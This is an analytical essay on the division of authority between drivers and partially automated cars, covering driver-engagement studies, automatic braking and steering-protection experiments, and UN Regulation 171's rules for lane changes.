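Supporters of manoeuvre-level control often argue that people who make decisions stay mentally involved in driving. The Ulm experiments can't confirm this, because participants were busy with a quiz or a memory task until the car needed their input. Research on cars that the driver must supervise offers a better test, since drivers in some of these studies are asked questions throughout the journey.

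The Auto Channel (2023) reported a study by Mishler and Chen at Old Dominion University in which 117 students supervised a simulated car for 45 minutes. Their attention declined during the drive, but asking them eight simple questions at random times led to faster and better responses to hazards.

Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng examined what kind of question works, and when, in two simulator experiments published in 2025 and described in NC State's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer*. On some drives, participants heard a beep and received a text question about either the road, such as whether the speed limit was still 55 miles per hour, or everyday matters such as breakfast. Other drives had no questions. On every drive, participants had to take over at some point.

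In the first experiment, 24 people were free to do other things, such as look at their phones. They took over best when they had been answering questions about the road. Everyday questions also worked better than none, which Feng attributes to relief from boredom. According to Bai's own summary, *driving engagement in partially automated driving*, the questions came about once a minute, and those about the road also reduced crashes and time spent on other activities.

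In the second experiment, another 24 people could earn money by solving anagrams on a phone while the car drove. They took over less well in every condition, and the questions made almost no difference. So the questions helped bored or mildly distracted drivers, but not those absorbed in something else, who needed help most.

Conversation has similar limits. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), drivers of a conditionally automated car talked to a language-model assistant meant to counter the fatigue of having nothing to do. Many said it kept sleepiness away and made them more alert. Others found it boring, and some said it made concentrating on the road harder.

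Bai and Feng's questions tested attention but gave the driver no authority, so their results don't show whether a real decision would hold attention better than a question about the speed limit. It might, because the answer has consequences. But a request to overtake comes only when the car is stuck, perhaps once in half an hour, which is too infrequent to replace a question every minute.

The anagram result raises a concern about approvals too. The Ulm car removed the memory task from its own screen before asking, so the task did not compete with the question for the driver's attention. It could not have removed a paperback or a phone, and a driver who wants to get back to either has a good reason to tap "yes" quickly.

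## When the car may overrule the driver

In the Ulm experiments, the car abandoned overtaking manoeuvres that the driver had just approved. Few people would object to that when another car is coming towards them, but it gives the car final authority. This conflicts with *human-centred automation*, a principle that aviation researchers developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Under this principle, people must have final authority over the machine because they are responsible for safety.

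Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, in which carmakers and government agencies have worked on driver assistance since 1991, adopted the same principle. *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) reports that the project's guidelines say a system should follow the driver's intentions and let the driver override it. But some cars already braked by themselves when the driver was too late, and Inagaki thought these went beyond human-centred automation.

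Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argued that safety sometimes requires the car to overrule the driver. Drivers overlook or misjudge hazards, and even a driver who understands the situation may have too little time to act. In *machine-initiated trading of authority*, the car decides to take over part of the driving for a moment. Inagaki and Sheridan analysed a driver who fails to brake and a driver who starts to change lane in front of a faster car.

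### A driver who fails to brake

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes sharply while the driver is looking elsewhere. The software first checks whether the situation is dangerous and then whether the driver is braking. If the driver is not, the car can sound a warning or apply the brakes. The warning prevents an accident with this probability:

P(warning works) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

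Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver, so the last factor disappears:

P(braking works) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

Suppose the software detects 95% of dangerous situations and recognises in 98% of them that the driver isn't braking, and that 80% of drivers respond to a warning in time. The warning then prevents 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80 = 74.5% of the accidents, and automatic braking prevents 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%. In 1,000 emergencies, automatic braking would prevent 186 more accidents than the warning. These calculations assume that the two checks fail independently and that braking always avoids the crash once it starts. The second assumption is optimistic at high speed.

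The software can also detect a danger that isn't there. The probability of a false intervention is the same for both kinds of help:

P(false intervention) = P(danger wrongly detected) × P(inaction detected)

A false warning is annoying and may lead the driver to ignore the next one. False braking can do more harm at the same error rate, because the car behind may hit the vehicle.

The formulas do not include how often each situation occurs, so they cannot be used on their own to weigh these errors against the accidents prevented. The table extends the illustration by assuming 10,000 safe situations for every emergency. The last column assumes that all crashes are equally bad and shows what share of false brakings would have to end in a crash to cancel out the advantage over a warning.

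| Dangers detected | Safe situations misjudged | Extra accidents prevented per 1,000 emergencies | False brakings in the same period | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 186 | 980 | 19% |
| 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 186 | 9,800 | 1.9% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000 | 137 | 9,800 | 1.4% |

False detections matter far more than missed dangers here, because safe situations are much more common. Engineers can reduce false detections by having the software wait and collect more data. Perhaps the best argument for letting the car act is that a car that brakes by itself can wait longer, and so judge more reliably, than one that must leave the driver time to respond to a warning.

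A third kind of error, failing to register that the driver is already braking, is less serious because the car just brakes a little harder than the driver expected. This should rarely happen, since the car can easily detect whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal.

### Automatic emergency braking on the road

The strongest current evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment data on 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Automatic emergency braking prevented 49.1% of crashes in which the equipped vehicle ran into the one ahead, and 55.3% of those with moderate or worse injuries. Across all such crashes, effectiveness rose from 44% to 53% with newer generations of the technology.

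These figures do not show how much of the benefit comes from letting the car act. Every vehicle with automatic braking also had a forward collision warning, and some drivers will have braked in response to the warning. PARTS knew only whether the manufacturer had fitted the system, not whether it was switched on. The figures count vehicles that hit the one ahead, so a car that braked unnecessarily and was struck from behind does not count against the system.

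The benefit was much smaller for pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles, possibly because they are harder to detect in time. Pedestrian emergency braking reduced frontal crashes with them by 8.5%.

Recent recalls and investigations give some idea of the harm from false braking. Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States in May 2026 because camera software could trigger the brakes unexpectedly, according to NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Consumer Reports wrote that the company had received 376 reports, including four crashes in which another vehicle hit a Hyundai from behind. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed an investigation covering 695,000 Teslas, lists about 25,900 incidents but no crashes or injuries. NHTSA also counted 347 suspected false-braking incidents among Daimler trucks, 24 of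 which involved a crash or fire.

About 1% of the Hyundai reports and 7% of the truck reports therefore involved a crash or fire. The true shares are probably lower, because few drivers report a harmless jolt. If the reported shares were accurate, the error rate in the table's second row would be just about tolerable for the Hyundais but not for the trucks.

Itoh wrote in *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* (2008) that Japan allowed automatic braking to reduce the damage from a crash but prohibited systems designed to avoid the crash altogether, because some people feared that drivers would rely on them too much. Inagaki, in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (2011), doubted that drivers would become so reliant. A driver using adaptive cruise control can relax for an hour, but emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, which is too short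 for the driver to do anything else. Most drivers also rarely see it work, so they have little experience that would lead them to trust it.

This overlooks how drivers behave during the rest of the journey. A driver who expects the car to brake in an emergency may look at a phone more often on every trip, even if the system never activates. There is some evidence that warnings have a similar effect. Itoh describes research in which some drivers who received early warnings began to wait for the alarm instead of judging the danger themselves, and braked much later when it failed to sound. However, any reliance on automatic braking has not cancelled out its benefit in the American crash data.

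### A driver who changes lane into a faster car

In the lane-change case, the driver wants to pass a slower vehicle and hasn't noticed a faster one coming up in the next lane. The car can warn the driver or resist the lane change. With *soft protection*, the steering wheel stiffens, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. With *hard protection*, the driver's steering has no effect for a while, and the car stays in its lane.

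The software now checks the driver first and the traffic second, and the probabilities of preventing an accident are:

P(warning works) = P(lane change detected) × P(danger detected) × P(driver heeds the warning)

P(soft protection works) = P(lane change detected) × P(danger detected) × P(driver gives way to the wheel)

P(hard protection works) = P(lane change detected) × P(danger detected)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software detects 90% of intended lane changes and 95% of the dangers, that 80% of drivers heed a warning, and that 90% give way to a stiffer wheel. The warning would then prevent 68% of the accidents, soft protection 77% and hard protection 86%.

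Warnings, a stiffened wheel and hard protection all interfere with a safe lane change equally often, with probability P(lane change detected) × P(danger wrongly detected). Such errors are hard to avoid, partly because a gap that one driver would happily use may look dangerous to another, and no single threshold suits both. A driver can ignore a mistaken warning and overpower a mistakenly stiffened wheel, but cannot override mistaken hard protection.

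The software can also misjudge what the driver intends. It may have to infer a lane change from glances at the side mirror, which is much less certain than measuring the brake pedal. If the driver was only looking, a warning is a nuisance, but a wheel that stiffens silently may go unnoticed because the driver isn't trying to turn it.

Mistaken hard protection can do much more harm than the missed lane change that Inagaki and Sheridan consider. Inagaki (2018) gives an example in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる*, a Japanese essay on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error. A petrol tanker suddenly brakes hard. The driver behind it cannot stop in time and swerves towards the next lane, where another car is approaching. Hard protection holds the car on course for the tanker. The software has correctly detected the approaching car, but the driver has chosen the lesser danger. Inagaki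 therefore prefers soft protection for lane changes, while accepting that some drivers will push through it by mistake and crash.

### Hard and soft protection in the simulator

Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, tested both basic cases on ten students in a moving simulator. The students did mental arithmetic while driving, to make them less aware of the traffic. In one scenario, roadworks closed their lane while a faster car was in their blind spot. In another, a car cut in front of them and braked sharply. Each scenario included two such events.

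| Collisions in 20 events | No help | Warning | Car acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change towards a hidden car | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Car cuts in and brakes | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Automatic braking did best in the second scenario, and the students accepted it as readily as a warning. In the lane-change scenario, hard protection did no better than the warning, contrary to what the formulas predict, and the students found it less acceptable. With so few drivers, a difference between one collision and three means little.

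A later experiment that Itoh describes replaced hard protection with soft protection, which stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver overpower it. When the only threat was a vehicle in the blind spot, all ten unaided drivers had an accident, compared with four of the ten who received a warning and none with the stiffer wheel. When there was also a second vehicle, further back and visible in the mirror, seven of ten unaided drivers had an accident, as did one driver with the stiffer wheel. A driver can feel from the wheel that something is wrong without knowing what it is, and Itoh suspects that this driver overpowered the wheel because they thought the car was reacting to the visible vehicle.

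*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared a warning, soft protection and hard protection. Hard protection prevented more collisions than soft, and this time drivers accepted it as readily as the other two. The other vehicle was in the driver's blind spot in both this experiment and the 2006 one, so the type of hazard does not explain why acceptance differed.

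These results favour hard protection as long as the software detects everything that matters. In *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*, Alzamili (2020) also tested cases where it doesn't. For 24 drivers, the steering wheel's resistance rose from 1 to 9.6 Nm, about as much force at the rim as holding up a five-kilogram bag, but they could overpower it. For another 24, the car ignored their steering and kept to its lane, although they could still brake. Each driver met two hazards that the system was designed to handle and two that it could not fully detect. In one of the hazards it could not fully detect, the system prevented a lane change into a motorcycle, and then the vehicle ahead suddenly stopped. Braking alone would almost certainly have been too late, so the driver had to steer.

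| Collisions in 48 events | Stiffer wheel | Steering ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Within the system's limits, from the side | 6 | 0 |
| Within the system's limits, with the vehicle ahead | 1 | 3 |
| Beyond the system's limits, from the side | 23 | 20 |
| Beyond the system's limits, with the vehicle ahead | 9 | 20 |

The automatic system prevented every side collision within its limits. When a hazard exceeded those limits, its drivers hit the vehicle ahead in more than twice as many events. Drivers also braked later with the automatic system, perhaps because they could no longer feel through the wheel what the car was doing. They preferred the automatic system for hazards it could handle and the stiffer wheel for the others.

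Across all events, there were 39 collisions with the stiffer wheel and 43 with the automatic system, which is hardly a difference. But half the hazards in the experiment were beyond the system's limits. If the system can detect most real hazards, hard protection would prevent more collisions than the stiffer wheel.

Alzamili then tried to combine the two. The *adaptive* system stiffened the wheel when the driver could see the other vehicle, and took over the steering only when that vehicle was in the blind spot. In Muslim and Itoh's *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, four groups of ten drivers each faced four hazards per driver. The group without help had 27 collisions in 40 events, compared with 10 for the group with the stiffer wheel, 5 for the group with the adaptive system and none for the group with automatic steering. Drivers nevertheless trusted the adaptive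 system more than the automatic one. The systems could detect every hazard in this experiment, so it could not show the weakness of hard protection seen in the first.

The adaptive system follows the rule that authority should not exceed ability, because it takes over only where the driver cannot see the danger. It also gives drivers more to learn, since the same movement of the wheel meets resistance in one case and has no effect in another. In a third experiment, 42 drivers used the system in weekly sessions. Collisions fell from 77 in 168 events without the system to 26 when they first drove with it, then to 8 and finally to none after further instruction and practice. Muslim and Itoh credit the training. But the drivers met the same types of hazard every week and there was no untrained comparison group, so it is unclear whether they understood the system better or had learned to expect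 another car.

### Authority, blame and acceptance

Supporters of human-centred automation have a practical argument as well as a moral one. Charles Billings, writing about aviation in 1997, argued that the user almost always knows more than the machine about the situation and its implications. The tanker example supports this view. Inagaki replies that whether this is true depends on the user. Airline pilots train throughout their careers, whereas most drivers receive no further training after getting their licence. Drivers also age and get tired, while machines are improving. This reply is good when the danger is simple and there is little time to act, as when the car ahead brakes. It is weaker for lane changes, where the driver may have a reason that the software cannot detect.

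The moral argument is that responsibility should not exceed authority, so if the car ignores the driver's steering, the driver should not be blamed for a crash that follows. HAVEit avoided this problem by letting drivers override even an emergency manoeuvre, while H-Mode's prototypes disconnected the driver as a last resort. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicle under control at all times.

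But the same rule can support the opposite conclusion. Inagaki and Sheridan consider it unwise to blame a driver who had full authority but too little time to use it. Blaming that driver is hardly fairer than blaming one whom the car has locked out. The formulas account for the accidents that a machine prevents, but someone must also be responsible for those it causes. If the car takes over when the driver has too little time to act, responsibility should pass to the manufacturer for as long as the driver cannot intervene.

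Drivers may still reject a system that would save them. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that drivers accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but dislike one that stops them from doing what they want. The 2006 results fit this idea, but the 2012 results and Alzamili's ratings within the system's limits do not. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, suggest instead that drivers accepted action by the car as long as it could not surprise them. This could explain more of the results, because a driver who knows about the hidden car has less reason to be surprised when the wheel stops working.

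Hard protection is easiest to defend when the driver's action contradicts the driver's own intention. Inagaki gives the example of someone in a car park who means to brake but stamps on the accelerator. If the car detects that it is in a car park and that the accelerator was pressed suddenly, it can cut the power and brake, as the driver intended. But the software has to infer that intention, and it could be wrong when a driver presses hard to climb a steep ramp.

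## Lane changes in cars on sale: who proposes, who confirms, who starts

Several cars on sale in 2026 can change lane on a motorway while the driver only supervises. They differ mainly in whether the driver has to order the lane change, approve one that the car proposes, or merely refrain from objecting.

### An indicator, a glance and no answer

General Motors introduced the first arrangement in 2021 models with Super Cruise, its hands-free system for mapped roads. A driver stuck behind a lorry uses the indicator, and the car looks for a gap and moves over. The indicator works much like an order in Conduct-by-Wire, but drivers already use it to announce lane changes. If the driver steers, the automation stops steering and a light on the wheel turns blue. The automation can resume once the car is back in the middle of a lane and the driver lets go of the wheel.

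BMW added the second arrangement to the 5 Series in 2023, first in Germany. The car proposes a lane change, and the driver confirms by looking at the exterior mirror. With the Ulm touchscreen, a driver could approve overtaking without checking for traffic behind. BMW's system removes this weakness because the check and the approval are the same movement. But people also look in the mirror to decide whether they want to change lane. A driver who looks, sees a fast car and decides to wait has made the same eye movement as one who agrees. The car then has to detect the fast car too, or the driver has to cancel the lane change.

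Tesla moved from the second arrangement to the third. Its 2018 motorway assistant proposed lane changes and waited for the driver to confirm them, and in 2019 the company let drivers turn off the confirmation. Its later Full Self-Driving (Supervised) starts lane changes by itself to follow the route or pass slower traffic. The driver can stop a lane change by taking over the steering, but at the time of Mueller and colleagues' study, doing so also switched off lane centring.

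One car can offer more than one arrangement. General Motors, for example, later added lane changes that Super Cruise starts by itself to pass slower traffic. A driver who expects the car to ask first might mistake the announcement of a lane change for a request for confirmation and wait for it to lapse, which would let the car go ahead.

Carmakers are also extending this kind of assistance to whole journeys. *Mercedes-Benz unveils hands-free driving* (Salisbury, 2026) reported that Mercedes was bringing hands-free driving and point-to-point assistance to Germany and the United States. The two countries regulate such systems very differently, so the same car may have less authority in one than in the other.

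### What the UN regulation requires

Most European countries, Japan and many others apply vehicle regulations drawn up at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which require a carmaker to obtain approval for a type of vehicle before selling it. One of them, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers "driver control assistance systems", which continuously help with both steering and speed while the driver supervises. UNECE places these systems at SAE Level 2.

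The regulation defines a manoeuvre more narrowly than most of the research does. The car must at least partly leave its lane or direction of travel, in a way that may affect other road users. Moving out to pass a lorry counts as a manoeuvre, but following one doesn't. The regulation covers three kinds of manoeuvre, which match the three arrangements.

| | Driver-initiated | Driver-confirmed | System-initiated |
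|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Driver orders the manoeuvre unprompted | Car proposes it | Car announces it |
| Driver's part | Give the order | Confirm the proposal | Object, if necessary |
| If the driver does nothing | Car stays in lane | Car stays in lane | Car changes lane |
| Traffic rules | Driver must ensure compliance | Car aims not to propose a breach | Car's design must aim at compliance |
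| Responsibility | Driver | Driver | Driver |

The original version, in force since September 2024, set conditions only for the first two kinds. It left the main requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres blank, and a later supplement removed references to these manoeuvres so that nobody would misread the references as permission, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a service that tracks vehicle rules.

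A car may propose a manoeuvre only for a good reason. Even after the driver confirms, the car has to check that the lane is free and that the reason still exists. If it proposed overtaking a lorry and the lorry then takes the next exit, the car should drop the proposal. Conduct-by-Wire did not check whether the reason still existed while it waited for a gap.

A revised version, the 01 series, became binding on 26 September 2025, according to the United Nations (2025). It allows cars to start manoeuvres themselves. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), which governments adopted with some changes, sets these conditions:

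- The car must be on a road that physically separates opposing traffic and bans pedestrians and cyclists.
- The car must not be in the hands-free mode.
- The driver must have time to reject the manoeuvre, and an easy way to do so.
- The car must not have asked the driver to look at the road in the previous seven seconds.

If the driver rejects a manoeuvre, the car must not start the same one again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. This rule keeps repeated attempts from wearing the driver down.

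The notice period matters because a driver who hasn't yet understood the announcement can't, in practice, refuse the manoeuvre. The original version provisionally set the period at three seconds or more where possible. The proposal replaced this with enough time to understand the manoeuvre and the traffic, which is a better aim but harder to test. In the Ulm overtaking experiment, drivers typically took 2.4 seconds to approve when the road looked clear. If refusing takes about as long, three seconds would be barely enough for an average driver and too short for a slow one.

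Under the proposal, a driver-confirmed manoeuvre can also start only if the car has detected that the driver recently looked where the manoeuvre requires. Walch and colleagues had recommended something similar after their overtaking experiments. System-initiated manoeuvres have to meet the same condition, so the second and third arrangements are more alike than their names suggest. If a glance at the mirror counts as confirmation in one car and as a precondition in another, the driver makes the same movement in both, and the camera cannot detect the difference in what the driver means by it.

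### How much room the car must leave

The regulation also limits how far a lane change may inconvenience the driver behind. UNECE requires that an approaching vehicle should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second behind the car that has moved out. From this, one can calculate the smallest acceptable gap at the moment the car begins to cross the lane marking:

d = (v_rear − v) × A + (v_rear − v)² / (2 × 3) + v × 1

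v is the speed of the car changing lane and v_rear is the speed of the vehicle behind, both in metres per second, and d is in metres. A is the assumed time before the driver behind brakes. It is 0.4 seconds if the car, while moving sideways towards the marking, has detected the full width of the vehicle behind for at least a second. Otherwise it is 1.4 seconds.

Suppose the car is following the lorry near Limburg at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) and another car is approaching in the left lane at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s). The gap must be at least 5.6 + 32.2 + 22.2 = 60 metres with the shorter reaction time, or 74 metres with the longer one.

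If the sensors detect no vehicle, the software has to assume that one is just beyond their range, travelling at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. Under that assumption, a rearward range of 100 metres would easily be enough. But parts of the German motorway network have no speed limit, and a driver approaching at 200 km/h from just beyond that range would have to brake at more than 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop, to keep the one-second gap.

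So a driver who looks in the mirror can still see something that the sensors cannot detect. People aren't especially good at judging the speed of distant headlights, but they can at least see them. This favours making the driver look before the car changes lanes, whoever gives the order.

The rules are slightly stricter for driver-confirmed lane changes. The car should aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake at all unless the traffic requires it. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, it must also allow for an undetected vehicle travelling at 110 km/h. The stricter rules make some sense, since the car proposes the lane change and the driver may confirm it without much thought.

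The car normally has to indicate for at least three seconds before crossing the lane marking, during which it travels 67 metres at 80 km/h. The indicator is meant for other road users, and under the 01 proposal it is not enough on its own to inform the car's driver.

### Watching the hands and eyes

Under the original regulation, a driver using the system must keep at least one hand on the wheel. If both hands are off for more than five seconds at speeds above 10 km/h, the car prompts the driver to put them back, but it can delay the prompt by another five seconds if the driver is watching the road. The 01 proposal lets the car omit this prompt on motorways at up to 130 km/h, but the car then reacts sooner when the driver looks away.

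The table shows the latest times at which the car must respond if a driver looks away from the road at 130 km/h and never looks back. The distances are for a constant 130 km/h.

| Response | Hands on the wheel | Hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the driver to look at the road | 5 s, 181 m | 3.5 s, 126 m |
| Makes the request more urgent | 8 s, 289 m | 6.5 s, 235 m |
| Tells the driver to take over steering | 13 s, 469 m | 11.5 s, 415 m |
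| Begins to bring the car to a safe stop | 18 s, 650 m | 16.5 s, 596 m |

Even the stricter limit is more than twice the 1.5 seconds that Franz allowed for a single glance at a Conduct-by-Wire device. A carmaker can warn earlier, and has to design for drivers who repeatedly look away. Under the 01 proposal, a driver who responds to a warning but soon looks away again for one second immediately gets another warning.

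UNECE acknowledges that these systems cannot tell whether the driver is mentally engaged. It also expects drivers to trust a better system more and supervise it less. After a year in which the car has started good lane changes, a driver may therefore still face the road but no longer consider whether to refuse one.

### Taking control back

Drivers can override the system at any time by steering, and by law the force needed must not exceed 50 newtons. An ordinary override can therefore take about as much force as drivers needed to overpower the stiffest wheel in Alzamili's experiment, which was meant to discourage dangerous lane changes. Carmakers can set a much lower force, and probably should for lane changes that the car starts by itself.

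Under the 01 proposal, steering ends a manoeuvre unless the driver is assisting it or making a small correction. Both versions let the driver steer around a pothole without switching the assistance off, which Conduct-by-Wire did not allow. But the software must now decide what counts as small. A driver who pulls slightly towards the old lane could be leaving more room for a motorcycle or starting to refuse the lane change.

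Braking overrides only the speed control, so a driver who taps the pedal does not unexpectedly get the steering back as well. In the original version, the car could resume controlling the speed only after the driver took a separate action. UNECE's proposal lets it resume by itself if the driver has slowed by no more than 30 km/h within two seconds. This is convenient after a brief tap, but if the driver braked because they disliked the car's plan, the car may accelerate again.

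The regulation also guards against a control deficit. Assistance must end if the driver accelerates beyond the country's highest speed limit. But in UNECE's example, the car should not stop steering while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

### More authority before more evidence

The regulations have expanded quickly. A 2018 amendment to an older steering regulation, UN Regulation No. 79, introduced automated lane changes that the driver initiates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation No. 171 then allowed such systems on roads other than motorways, according to ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way*. Its 01 series of amendments followed a year after the regulation took effect.

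Governments adopted a further version, the 02 series, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, says in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that this version lets cars start manoeuvres with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, and with hands on the wheel on all other roads, including city streets.

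The 02 series is not yet in force in early December 2026. As the European Commission (2025) explains, countries have six months after formal notification to block such an amendment. Separate rules for fully automated cars, adopted at the same June session, take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). By contrast, a driver using a system approved under Regulation No. 171 must keep supervising.

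At the responsible working party's January 2026 meeting, Norway's representative worried that combining hands-free driving with system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough to extend. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The chair of the working party invited all delegations to send safety data.

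That answer reasonably explains how the drafters divided their work, but it doesn't answer China's question. Each step gave the car more authority, and a lack of known defects in driver-confirmed lane changes is weak evidence of how drivers supervise lane changes they didn't request. In May, Norway also asked about the safety benefit of extending some motorway provisions to "highway-like" roads, and China objected that the term didn't fit its road classification.

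ETSC objects that the car may do more of the driving while the driver remains fully liable for it. This resembles the worst violation of the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, except that the driver can still refuse. Whether the power to refuse justifies full responsibility depends on the driver noticing the announcement and having the time and knowledge to judge it. The monitoring required by the rules is a much better check on whether the driver notices the announcement than on whether the driver knows enough to judge it.

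The proposed 01 text also changes the definition of "dynamic control". The original definition made the driver alone "in charge and responsible" for it. The proposal removes those words, although its introduction still leaves responsibility with the driver.

### The duty to stay in control

Internationally, the driver's responsibility is based on the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Article 13.1 requires drivers to keep their vehicle under control in all circumstances, so that they can take proper care and carry out every manoeuvre required of them. A strict reading might seem to rule out any car that steers itself into another lane.

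An amendment that took effect in 2016 removed most of the doubt. Under it, a system is compatible with this duty if it meets the relevant international technical regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. All three lane-change arrangements can meet these terms, so the convention gives little reason to prefer one over another. Another amendment, in force since 2022, lets an automated driving system that complies with national law satisfy the requirement for a driver, but someone supervising a Level 2 car is still the driver.

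The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention. It belongs to the older Geneva Convention of 1949, which also requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles, and state laws set most of drivers' duties. The larger difference is that American carmakers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, and don't need an authority to approve a lane-change function first. Tesla could therefore drop the compulsory confirmation in 2019, a year after the UN rules had begun to allow automated lane changes on the driver's initiative.

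The American regulator, NHTSA, acts mainly after cars go on sale. It can investigate defects and order recalls, and manufacturers have to report certain crashes involving driver assistance to it. ETSC points out that the European Union has no central agency doing this and describes Europe as "driving blind" by comparison. This is slightly overstated, because a supplement to the 01 series gives national approval authorities guidance on exchanging information about incidents through a shared database, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025). However, such an exchange falls well short of an independent investigator with public records.

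### Why crash data can't yet settle who should start

Early road tests show how difficult it is to judge an arrangement separately from the car. In 2019, after Tesla made confirmation optional, Consumer Reports tested the lane-change function on American motorways. Its testers found that the car cut in too close in front of others and sometimes passed on the wrong side, and they often had to intervene. These were failures of driving ability. With confirmation switched on, an attentive driver might have prevented some of these manoeuvres by not confirming them, but the same software would still have proposed them. The tests are also seven years old, so they provide little evidence about current software.

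The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, prefers that the driver decide when to change lanes. To do well in the ratings it introduced in 2024, a system must require the driver to start or confirm every lane change. Eleven of the first 14 systems received the lowest of four grades, although weak driver monitoring and other missing safeguards also counted against them. The ratings are based on what IIHS expects to keep drivers involved and do not measure crashes under each arrangement.

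Official crash counts are too coarse for that comparison. Regulation No. 171 defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a crash in which the system was on and someone needed medical help, or in which airbags or similar protection deployed. This definition does not separate crashes in which the car drifted into a barrier from those in which it started a bad lane change. To compare the arrangements, an investigator would also need to know who started the manoeuvre, when the car announced it and where the driver was looking.

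Crash risk also depends on how often a car changes lane. Schreiber's drivers made 14% fewer lane changes when they had to order each one, and a car that starts its own may well make more. If, to use invented figures, one car changes lane 15 times per 100 kilometres and another 30 times, and both crash twice per million lane changes, the second has twice as many lane-change crashes per kilometre, even though its maker could truthfully report that its lane changes are no more dangerous.

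Even the rate at which drivers cancel lane changes is ambiguous. If drivers stop 10 out of 1,000 lane changes that the car starts, the car may have started 10 bad ones, all of which the drivers caught, or 40, of which they missed 30. Fewer cancellations after a software update could mean that the car drives better or that drivers supervise it less.

A useful test would keep the car and its software the same and vary only whether the driver must confirm a lane change. Comparing brands is less useful, because a carmaker that lets the car start lane changes may also fit better sensors, restrict the function to easier roads or attract different customers. Tesla's optional setting came close to such a test, but drivers chose it for themselves, and those who turned confirmation off probably trusted the car more to begin with. A carmaker could assign the setting at random to consenting owners for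 a few months, record glances and near misses as well as crashes, and have independent reviewers judge each lane change from the video without knowing which setting was active.
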